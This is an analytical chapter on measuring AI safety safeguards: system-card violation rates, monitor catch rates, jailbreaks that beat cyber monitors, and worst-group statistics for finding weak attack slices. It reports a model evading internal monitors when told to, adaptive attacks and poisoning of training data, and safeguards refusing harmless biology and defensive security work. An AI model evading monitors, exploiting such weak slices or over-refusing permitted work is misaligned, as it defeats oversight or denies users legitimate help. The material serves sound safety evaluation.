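Some of the evidence on Fable's safeguards came from its system card, Anthropic's own report on how it tested the model before release. The company that writes a system card chooses the tests and decides which results to break down.

That choice can change the results a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.95% of the model's outputs don't violate the company's harassment policy, but the figure is 79% on another test in the same card.

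### Two tests of the same categories

The 99.95% figure is for ordinary traffic. OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each. An automated grader then labelled the new answers. The 79% figure also comes from conversations that resemble real use, but OpenAI chose these because its existing models didn't yet handle them well.

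The table shows how often answers violated the policy in the nine categories that both tests cover. The ordinary-traffic figures are violations per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Hard prompts, GPT-5.2 | Hard prompts, GPT-5.4 | Ordinary traffic, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary traffic, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% | 21.0% | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Violence (gore) | 9.1% | 16.9% | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 6.7% | 59.5 | 47.1 |
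| Hate | 2.1% | 5.7% | 27.1 | 20.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 3.4% | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% | 2.9% | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% | 1.3% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Extremism | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 7.7% | 0% | 12.6 | 10.1 |

GPT-5.4 violated the harassment policy about 450 times as often on the hard prompts as in ordinary traffic. The two rates are compatible because they are averages over very different mixes of prompts. If the hard prompts are typical of the difficult harassment prompts in real traffic, such prompts make up at most about one in 450 of all prompts, because at that share they would account for every violation.

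The 99.95% is a share of all answers, most of which have nothing to do with harassment, so it doesn't show how often the model handles harassment requests safely. If all the violations come from prompts that ask for harassing content, GPT-5.4 complies with about 5% of those prompts if they make up one in 100 of the total, and about 47% if they make up one in 1,000. OpenAI doesn't say what share of prompts ask for harassing content.

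The ordinary-traffic estimate better predicts how much prohibited content a model will produce if people keep using it as they do now. OpenAI uses it mainly to check that a new model won't cause a large increase in such content. The hard prompts better show which difficult cases a model still gets wrong. Neither test measures what happens when an attacker looks for a weakness in the new model, because both use conversations that people had with older models.

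A new model can also do better than its predecessor on one test and worse on the other. For harassment, hate and both kinds of sexual content, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on hard prompts but better in ordinary traffic. The declines on hard prompts may be due to chance, since OpenAI found statistically significant changes only for self-harm and nonviolent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 did better.

The ranking of the categories also changes. Gore has the second-highest violation rate on hard prompts but the fifth-highest in ordinary traffic. Nonviolent wrongdoing has no violations on hard prompts but about 10 per 100,000 in ordinary traffic, twice the rate for sexual content involving minors.

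### When the test changes between cards

Comparing figures from different cards is risky, even when the category has the same name. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a 13.2% violation rate on hard hate prompts, more than double GPT-5.4's 5.7%. OpenAI traced the higher rate to requests to translate hateful text, and such translations don't break its policy.

The scores of older models also changed. In March, GPT-5.2 violated the policy on 7.7% of hard prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing, which made GPT-5.4's 0% look like a large gain. By April, GPT-5.2's violation rate was 0.7%. OpenAI says it compares against the latest versions of its earlier models and that scores vary between runs.

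The ordinary-traffic estimates shifted even more. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would violate the harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 turns. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave an estimate of about 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models released together. OpenAI considers the two estimates not comparable because it changed its method so much in between, so the sixfold drop may not reflect an improvement in the model.

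OpenAI also ran both models through the new method, which, like standardisation, compares them on the same mix of conversations. Harassment did not change significantly, so the switch in method probably explains most of the apparent improvement. The only significant changes in prohibited content were a rise in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a fall in unsafe mental health answers, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so either change could be due to chance.

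OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did at least as well as Sol in every category of hard prompts. The chapter on model safety has no matching estimate for ordinary chat traffic. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside commentary, notes that gore is the only hard-prompt category in which Astra's score isn't close to the maximum. A test that nearly every new model passes can't show which model is safer, which is why OpenAI introduced these hard prompts after its models had begun to pass an older set.

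A fixed set of hard prompts also tends to favour the newest model. OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks that automated attackers had designed to beat earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't just learned the attackers' patterns, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data.

### The model's behaviour and the monitor's catch rate

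All these figures describe the model alone, without monitors. A model that gives unsafe answers to 21% of hard prompts could be paired with a monitor that stops nearly all of those answers. To work out how many unsafe answers reach users, an operator also needs to know what share the monitor stops.

OpenAI's biology results show that separate failure rates for the model and the monitor aren't enough to calculate how often both fail. Without monitors, Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe biology prompts. The monitor missed 5.2% of the biology examples in its own test. Suppose both rates held for the same set of prompts. About 0.3% of the prompts would get past both if the failures were independent, but 5.2% would if the monitor missed only prompts that the model also answered unsafely. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its monitors to make their failures less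 correlated, but it doesn't publish how often both fail on biology prompts.

### The two-stage monitor in GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 already had the same kind of two-stage monitor as GPT-6 Astra. A fast topic classifier runs first, followed by a slower reasoning model that decides what type of threat, if any, an answer poses and blocks the answer if that type counts as high-risk. The monitor covers only cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks, so readers can't combine its results with the figures for harassment or hate.

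For Sol and Terra (a cheaper model in the same family), OpenAI added topic classifiers that read the model's internal activity. These run alongside the older classifiers, and the reasoning model checks any message that either kind flags.

OpenAI published these catch rates for the whole system.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

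The examples are deliberately difficult. They include borderline cases from real traffic, conversations OpenAI's investigators found, and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour. The 80.6% is therefore comparable to a hard-prompt score, and the monitor could catch a higher share of ordinary misuse.

OpenAI doesn't explain how the three rows relate. If "overall" means that the monitor flagged either the prompt or the answer, the prompt check caught about half of what the answer check missed in biology, but only about 4% in cybersecurity. By the formula for joint misses, the correlation between the two checks' misses would then be about 0.39 in biology and 0.82 in cybersecurity.

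The card gives no catch rate for either stage. Because both stages must flag an example for the system to block it, each stage's catch rate must be at least as high as the overall rate. Either stage could have missed the 19.4% of cybersecurity examples that got through. If the topic classifier missed them, lowering its threshold might catch many of them, but would also send more conversations to the reasoning model. If the reasoning model cleared them, changing the topic classifier would not help. OpenAI did publish a catch rate for the first stage in 2025, for ChatGPT agent.

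The card also omits the monitor's false alarm rate, the number of test examples and any breakdown by type of attack. It gives one set of results for all three GPT-5.6 models, although the smallest, Luna, lacks the classifiers that read internal activity.

An adaptive attacker could evade the monitors much more often than these catch rates suggest. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. It had information that real attackers wouldn't have, such as the reasoning of the second-stage monitor. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

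OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the rate fell to 0%, but this figure covers only that jailbreak.

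### Ten times more blocked activity

OpenAI also says that Sol's cyber safeguards "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. This is a ratio of two amounts, and OpenAI gives neither. Suppose a monitor checks N conversations, of which a share h is harmful. With a catch rate of d and a false alarm rate of f, it blocks

N × (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

conversations. An increase in any of these four quantities would increase the total, and only an increase in d means that the monitor catches a larger share of attacks.

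Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful. An old monitor blocks 500 of these and 500 harmless ones, while a new monitor blocks 800 harmful and 9,200 harmless ones. The new monitor blocks ten times as many conversations, but the catch rate rises only from 50% to 80%, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.05% to 0.92%.

A better catch rate probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the monitor's catch rate would have had to rise from about 8% to 80.6%. OpenAI also found that the second-stage reasoning model performed about as well as the one it used for GPT-5.5.

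Wider coverage may explain some of the increase. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI blocked individual cyber messages only on services where it doesn't retain customers' data, and only for users outside its trusted-access programme. Elsewhere, it acted against malicious users later. The GPT-5.6 monitor scans all conversations.

"Potentially harmful" is also a broad term, since security professionals make many of the same requests as attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can interfere with harmless work, and it lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Judging the tenfold claim would require the share of conversations blocked before and after the change, and an estimate of how many of the blocked conversations were harmful.

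### Stricter or more accurate

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again measured the monitor's performance end to end. The Astra card also includes an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio measured both kinds of error by checking how often the model and its safeguards together refused harmful and harmless biology requests.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
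|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra refused many more of the harmful requests than Sol, but it also refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. On this test, Astra may therefore be stricter without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the safeguards gave every request a score, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests followed normal distributions with equal spread. Lowering Sol's threshold until it refused 4.7% of harmless requests would then raise its refusals of harmful ones to about 86%. Sol's 1% refusal rate on harmless requests is rounded, so the estimate could be anywhere from about 82% to 91%.

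OpenAI's own test of the models without monitors suggests a real improvement. Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the most severe biology prompts, down from 5.7% for Sol, while unnecessary refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

OpenAI measures how much defensive cybersecurity work its safeguards prevent. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing code to demonstrate a vulnerability. With Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The model can clearly do this work, so the safeguards must account for nearly all of the difference. Whether those blocks are false alarms depends on who makes the request, as with the exploit demonstration in the dispute over Fable 5.

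### Monitors of AI agents

A monitor's catch rate on an AI agent's ordinary reasoning doesn't apply to a model told to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to. Forkast put the catch rate in such tests below 11% for a monitor that reads only Astra's reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

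## Measuring and training for the worst-off group

OpenAI's system cards break results down by subject, such as harassment or biology. If a monitor missed attacks that used a particular disguise across many subjects, this breakdown would not show it. Every breakdown has this problem, because it covers only the categories that somebody thought to name.

Machine-learning researchers have developed tools that search for groups on which a model performs poorly, measures that don't need a list of groups, and training methods that improve results for the worst-off group. They developed most of these for medical scans and photographs, where nobody is trying to fool the model.

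### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a neural network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain.

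The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It had probably learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. It did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis, since a collapsed lung can kill if left untreated but is usually harmless once drained.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain distinct unlabelled groups and the model does worse on some of them. They also found it in X-rays of hip fractures, where a network that caught 98.1% of all the fractures caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 96%.

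The researchers describe three ways to look for hidden groups. Experts can list the groups in advance and label the test data, but they will miss any group they don't think of. Somebody can read through the errors, as the radiologist did, and hope to notice a pattern. Or an algorithm can sort the data into clusters and compare their error rates.

Reading a monitor's errors works well for finding a weak group if that group is common enough. In a test of 1,000 attacks, the hypothetical monitor with slices A, B and C misses about 35, and 18 of those belong to C. A tester who read all 35 would probably notice that C was overrepresented. If C made up one attack in 1,000 instead of one in 50, it would contribute about one miss, which would not stand out from the others.

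### Searching for clusters of errors

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering algorithm on the X-rays. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, it produced one cluster with many errors, in which 17% of cases had a drain, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of spotting the cause. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same algorithm failed to separate the groups the researchers already knew about.

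Later tools also use the model's errors to form the clusters. One is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It first uses a separate model, trained on images and text together, to turn each input into a list of numbers, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looks for clusters of inputs that have similar numbers, the same correct label and the same prediction, such as birds that the model being tested failed to recognise. Finally, it searches a list of phrases for the one that best matches each cluster.

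To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a known weak group. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and in others a misleading clue usually went with the right answer, as drains did with collapsed lungs. Domino found 36% of the weak groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. The researchers warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

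The results depend heavily on which numbers are clustered. On photographs, clustering the classifier's own internal activity was nearly 15 percentage points less precise than using a separate model. This is probably because training teaches networks to ignore details irrelevant to their task, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests. If a monitor's internal activity barely reflects some trait of a prompt, clustering that activity won't separate the prompts that have it. Testers should therefore use a different model to look for a monitor's weak slices.

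Newer tools do better on standard benchmarks, but they need more human input. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four image datasets with two known weak groups each. For each group, it took the best-matching cluster and measured what share of the cluster's ten most typical members belonged to the group. Depending on the dataset and model, the average was 41% to 86% for Domino, 5% to 21% for simple clustering and 78% to 100% for the paper's own method. But that method works only on models that first predict labelled concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then base their answer on those. Somebody has to supply the concepts, and the method may do worse if the list leaves out the one that matters.

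A cluster is useful only if people can work out what it means. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students clusters of photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. One correct answer might be "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average.

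| What the students saw | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| Clusters from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Clusters from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's lead over the random mistakes was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted nearly all the photographs in a cluster were no more likely to be correct than the rest. Because the algorithms look for errors, they can pick out the failures within a group that the detector usually handles well, such as snowy scenes. For three quarters of the clusters, at least one of three students described the cluster differently from the others.

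A tester who finds a cluster of missed attacks should therefore collect new attacks that fit the cluster's description before concluding that the monitor is weak against them. None of these tools can find a kind of attack that is missing from the test set.

### Averaging the worst tail

Developers can also measure how poorly a monitor could perform on its worst-off group without identifying that group. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines a model's worst-case subpopulation performance as its highest average loss over any group that makes up at least a share α of the inputs. For a monitor, this is the highest miss rate over any group that makes up at least a share α of the attacks.

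The tester first chooses some attributes, Z, such as language, length and topic. Write μ(Z) for the miss rate on attacks with those attributes. There are far too many possible groups to check one at a time, but a standard result reduces the search to a single number, η:

W_α = min over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / α }

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The result is the average miss rate over the worst share α of attacks, and η is the cutoff that separates those attacks from the rest. Financial analysts call the same formula conditional value at risk and use it to estimate the average loss on a portfolio's worst days.

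For the invented monitor, slices A, B and C make up 90%, 8% and 2% of attacks and have miss rates of 1%, 10% and 90%. With α at 10%, a cutoff of 0 gives 35%, a cutoff of 10% gives 26% and a cutoff of 50% gives 58%. The minimum is 26%. Averaging the worst tenth of attacks directly gives the same answer, since that tenth consists of all of C and all of B:

(2% × 90% + 8% × 10%) / 10% = 26%

| Smallest group considered (α) | Worst-case miss rate |
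|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 2% or less | 90% |

The measure equals the aggregate miss rate at α = 100% and rises to the miss rate of the worst slice once α is small enough.

An operator who can't decide on α can start from the highest acceptable miss rate instead. If that is 20%, the smallest group size that meets it is about 13%. Any group that can be defined from the chosen attributes and makes up at least 13% of attacks has a miss rate of 20% or less. Smaller groups may have much higher miss rates. Li and colleagues call this minimum group size a certificate of robustness, and a smaller one is better.

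They suggest basing α on the size of a group that the developer wants to protect. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the least common racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of patients, so an α of 5% covers that group and any other of the same size, including groups defined by several traits at once. In the same data, errors for combinations of age and race differed in ways that neither trait showed separately.

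The result depends on which attributes the tester records. If the tester records only language, and the attacks in C are spread evenly over all languages, the worst-case miss rate is 3.5% for every α, which hides the weakness. If the attributes instead identified every individual attack, the worst group would include every miss, and the measure would be the aggregate miss rate divided by α, or 35% at α = 10%. That figure would not show which kinds of attack the monitor is weak against.

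Estimating μ(Z) takes care because a tester sees only whether the monitor caught each attack, not the miss rate for that attack's combination of attributes. Li and colleagues train a second model on half the data to predict the miss rate from the attributes. They apply it to the other half, average the highest predictions and correct the result using the actual losses there. As with retesting a weak slice, using separate data keeps chance from exaggerating the worst result.

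### Training for the largest group loss

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss over the training data, so it can neglect rare groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the model θ that makes the largest group loss as small as possible:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss on group g. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so an upper bound on the largest group loss also bounds the average loss on any mix of the groups.

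*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a practical way to do this for large networks. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it takes an example from one group and multiplies that group's weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the model to do better on the example, adjusting it more if the group's weight is larger. Groups with high losses gain weight until the model improves on them. For example, with three equally weighted groups, a step size of 0.1 and a loss of 2, the sampled group's weight would rise from 33% to 38%.

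The researchers tested the method on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction.

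| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, ordinary training | 97.0% | 94.9% | 82.8% |
| Average accuracy, group DRO | 93.5% | 92.9% | 81.4% |
| Worst group, ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Worst group, rare groups given more weight | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Worst group, group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Group DRO weights groups by difficulty during training. It raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Giving rare groups more weight worked nearly as well on the photographs but failed on MultiNLI, because a rare group isn't always a difficult one.

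These results required strong regularisation, which means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data. With the usual settings, group DRO did not help on CelebA, where both methods got 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Both networks were large enough to memorise their training data, and they classified almost every training photograph correctly, even in the rarest group. Every group's loss was therefore near zero, which left group DRO almost nothing to improve. The gap between groups appeared only on new photographs.

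Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large network weights a thousand times stronger. The networks could no longer memorise all the training photographs, so accuracy had to fall on some of them. With ordinary training, it fell on the rare group, and accuracy on new photographs from that group dropped to 37.8%. With group DRO, it was 86.7%. Stopping training early had a similar effect to strengthening the penalty.

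### Results from 2025 and 2026

Group DRO remains a standard method, but recent studies have found several practical problems with it. The most basic is that it needs a group label for every training example, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that hospitals often lack the records needed to define the groups that matter.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group DRO and four other correction methods on image classifiers trained on little data with very strong misleading clues. They also tried replacing human group labels with labels from an automated tool, but the tool had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Even with correct labels, the data set aside for choosing settings contained too few examples from the rare groups to make the choice reliable. Methods that use explanations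 of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

When the dataset is small, group DRO with a large step size can put nearly all the weight on one hard group, according to *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026). One group in that study, women with a particular lung cancer, had only five training scans. The study adds a penalty that pushes the group weights closer to equal.

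A deeper problem is that a few examples may not represent their group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, split standard datasets so that the rare group's test examples differed from its training examples. Existing methods did much worse on these splits. Their own method did well because it also prepares for inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, and it allows for larger differences in smaller groups.

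### Against an attacker

Worst-case subpopulation performance covers only groups that make up at least a share α of inputs. This is equivalent to assuming that no kind of input will become more than 1/α times as common as it was in the test. At α = 10%, that means no more than ten times as common.

Such a limit is reasonable for many changes in who uses a service, but an attacker can easily exceed it. If every attacker switched to slice C, it would become 50 times as common. If C instead made up one attack in 10,000, it would become 10,000 times as common, and covering that increase would require an α of 0.01%. A test set of 10,000 attacks would have a 37% chance of containing no example of C. The invented monitor's certificate for groups of 13% or more therefore offers no protection against an attacker who looks for a rare weakness.

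Group DRO has no such limit, because it covers every mix of the listed groups, including one made up entirely of C. But it assumes that the attacks within each group will resemble those in the training data, and an attacker can change the attacks within a group as well as the mix of groups.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows that monitors that read a model's internal activity can do much worse when prompts are reworded. On prompts like those in their training data, the monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998. On reworded prompts, with thresholds set to match the false alarm rate of the model's own refusals (typically about 4.5%), a linear probe caught 31% of the harmful ones, while the model itself refused 32%. The study didn't use group DRO, but group DRO could not have protected the monitors from wording that was absent from all of its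 training groups.

An attacker can also invent a new kind of attack. Before it exists, the test set has no examples of it, so no value of α covers it and nobody can list it as a group. Training on the attacks that one method finds may not help much against those that another finds. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a genetic search got past the guard model in only 3 of the 58 cases where an attack that rewrites requests succeeded.

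Jo and colleagues' margin helps with small changes because it accounts for inputs missing from the training data. However, it only covers shifts in the model's internal activity up to a set size, while attackers can change a request in any way that still produces something useful. A wide enough margin might cover more attacks, but Sagawa and colleagues caution that preparing for too broad a range of changes makes models overly pessimistic. In a monitor, that would probably mean more false alarms.

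These methods remain useful against gaps a developer already knows about. Suppose training for the worst group changed the invented monitor's catch rates from 99%, 90% and 10% to 97%, 88% and 80%. The overall catch rate would fall slightly, from 96.5% to 95.9%, but an attacker who used only C would get past the monitor 20% of the time instead of 90%. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers generally became more robust as the researchers added known ways of disguising text to the training data.

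Improving a model on one group can help or harm its results on others. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that fixing errors on one weak group of images also improved results on groups that shared a trait with it. But adding suffix attacks to MTK's reference bank made MTK worse at catching other attacks on Llama-3. Group DRO can limit such harm because it increases a group's weight in training when that group's loss rises.

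These methods are also useful for natural variation. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. Doctors may change which tests they order, but they aren't trying to confuse the model. Similarly, most people who write to a chatbot in Igbo, make typing mistakes or paste in long documents aren't trying to evade its monitor. A company expanding into a new country could use these methods to prepare for a different mix of languages.

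Attacks that take little effort fall in between. Someone who copies a published jailbreak chooses from a list that the developer can also read. If the developer treats each published technique as a group, group DRO directly reduces the success of whichever one works best. It does less against people who alter a technique, and nothing against those who can invent their own.

Operators who train a monitor this way also have to include harmless inputs. If the only groups were harmful prompts in each language, the monitor could reduce its largest loss by learning to flag everything in Igbo. Sagawa and colleagues define their groups by both the correct answer and the misleading clue. A monitor trained with the same kind of groups would need separate ones for harmful and harmless Igbo prompts. Plain group DRO would then treat misses and false alarms as equally important, which few operators want,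 so most would have to scale the losses first.

Attackers may be able to exploit the training. Some methods find neglected groups by giving extra weight to examples the model gets wrong, and examples an attacker planted in the training data can look much the same. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found that such methods can amplify the planted examples and make the attack more effective. A developer who retrains a monitor on difficult prompts from real traffic would need to check where those prompts came from.

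## How to choose the slices to report

Group DRO and every published breakdown need someone to list the slices first. A tester could divide the same attacks by language, length, subject, source or dozens of other traits, and most of these divisions would reveal nothing useful. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that such choices affect both the results and the conclusions people can draw, and argues that evaluators should document these choices.

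### Four tests for a slice

A slice clearly deserves its own row in a breakdown if it passes four tests:

- An attacker can move into it cheaply.
- A success there is worth something to the attacker.
- There is a reason to expect the monitor to do better or worse there than elsewhere.
- The tester can collect enough items to measure the difference.

Here is how six common traits do on these tests.

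| Trait | Cheap to switch? | Success still useful? | Reason to expect a difference | Enough items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes, with free translation tools | Yes, if the model knows the language well | Guards train mostly on English | Yes, but translations need checking |
| Length | Yes | Usually | Harmless text can dilute a probe's score | Yes, but long inputs are expensive to run |
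| Attack family | Yes, once somebody publishes it | Depends on how much the disguise impairs the model | Monitors may not have trained on it | Usually |
| Number of turns | Yes, with some patience | Yes | Each message may look harmless by itself | Harder, because each turn depends on the last answer |
| Topic | No | Only to people who want that topic | Developers train monitors on some topics and not others | Varies |
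| Severity | No | More useful as severity rises | Severe requests may be easier to recognise | Often too few |

A breakdown by topic is worth publishing because it shows which harms a monitor barely covers. But the lowest catch rate over all topics doesn't predict which topic attackers will choose, since somebody who wants help with a cyberattack gains nothing by asking for hate speech instead. Severity is most useful for deciding how high a catch rate each topic needs.

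Sangfor's experience supports reporting catch rates by both attack family and topic. Ming and colleagues report that the threats that most often get past the company's guard are new jailbreak techniques and harmful topics missing from the guard's training data, such as requests for help with gambling operations.

When a slice has too few items, testers often merge it with another. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues grouped twelve standard hazards into seven categories, partly because there was too little public training data on some of them. They put weapons in with violent crime, for example. The catch rate for that merged category could be high even if the monitor missed most requests about weapons, so a tester who merges slices should list the small one as unmeasured.

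Combining traits quickly produces too many slices. Ten languages, twelve attack families, three lengths and two kinds of conversation make 720 combinations. At 59 attacks each, the minimum for showing a catch rate above 95%, a tester would need 42,480 attacks. Reporting each trait separately is more practical, with a combination added only when there is a specific reason to suspect that the monitor does poorly on it.

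### Level catch rates in PIDS-Bench

A breakdown can look thorough and still miss important weaknesses. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text from a user or an outside source meant to override a model's instructions. It divided the attacks into six subtypes, such as role play and direct orders to ignore earlier instructions. Two detectors trained for the paper, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, caught between about 96% and 100% of the attacks in every subtype.

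The largest failures were false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of harmless prompts on subjects such as security and system instructions. It flagged 81.1% when prompts of this kind were reformatted, for example as an entry in a data file. DistilBERT caught over 99% of attacks written in medical, legal or financial language, but only 43.5% of those in the language of programming.

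There was little reason to expect large differences between the subtypes, because the training data included all six. The boundaries between subtypes are also partly arbitrary, because a set of rules assigned each attack to the first subtype it matched. The similar results across subtypes are little evidence of how the detectors would perform on subtypes they never saw, or against attackers who adapt, since the test used fixed attacks.

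The source of the harmless prompts mattered too. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts about security to DeBERTa's training data, its false alarm rate on similar prompts written for the benchmark fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but its rate on prompts from public collections barely changed (31.4% to 31.0%). A tester who used only the prompts written for the benchmark would have thought the problem was solved.

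### F1 and the Poly-Guard categories

Topic made a much larger difference in a test of 19 guards by Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*. Their dataset, which is separate from the guard model called PolyGuard, has more than 100,000 examples based on the published rules of companies, regulators and professional bodies. They report F1, which combines the catch rate R with precision P, the share of flags that are correct:

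F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

About half of the examples in the dataset are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have a precision of about 0.5, a catch rate of 1 and an F1 of about 0.667. The average guard's F1 was only slightly higher than that on hate speech, and far lower on identity misrepresentation. A low F1 can result from misses or false alarms, but misses are the more likely cause here, because the guards' average precision across all the social media examples was 70.1% and their average catch rate was 47.9%.

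An average score over topics can also rise while the score on an important topic falls. From Llama Guard 1 to Llama Guard 4, average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions.

The same study found that 12 of 14 guards did better on conversations than on single requests for code, and 13 of 14 did for cybersecurity. In contrast, *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard let through 3.0% of one kind of suffix attack but at least 98.5% of conversations from a multi-turn attack. Without a guard, that multi-turn attack also succeeded more often than most, at 16.3% compared with an average of 11.0% for the six families in the test. A long conversation can give a guard more evidence, but an attacker can also use it to spread a request over messages that look harmless. A breakdown by number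 of turns should therefore separate ordinary conversations from those designed to evade the monitor.

### Between the mean and the minimum

A reader comparing several monitors may still want one number. The most familiar choices are the aggregate (or pooled) catch rate and an equal-weight average of the slices' catch rates. The harmonic mean, K / Σ(1/d_i) for K slices with catch rates d_i, gives low catch rates more influence. A floor sets a minimum catch rate that every slice must reach.

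The table applies all four to the invented monitor with slices A, B and C, to the version retrained for its worst group, and to a rival. All three monitors have the same false alarm rate.

| Monitor | A (90% of attacks) | B (8%) | C (2%) | Pooled | Equal weight | Harmonic mean | Floor of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 90% | 10% | 96.5% | 66.3% | 24.8% | Fails |
| Retrained | 97% | 88% | 80% | 95.9% | 88.3% | 87.8% | Passes |
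| Rival | 99% | 97% | 70% | 98.3% | 88.7% | 86.5% | Fails |

The retrained monitor comes last on the pooled rate, second on the equal-weight average and first on the harmonic mean. It is the only monitor that passes the floor.

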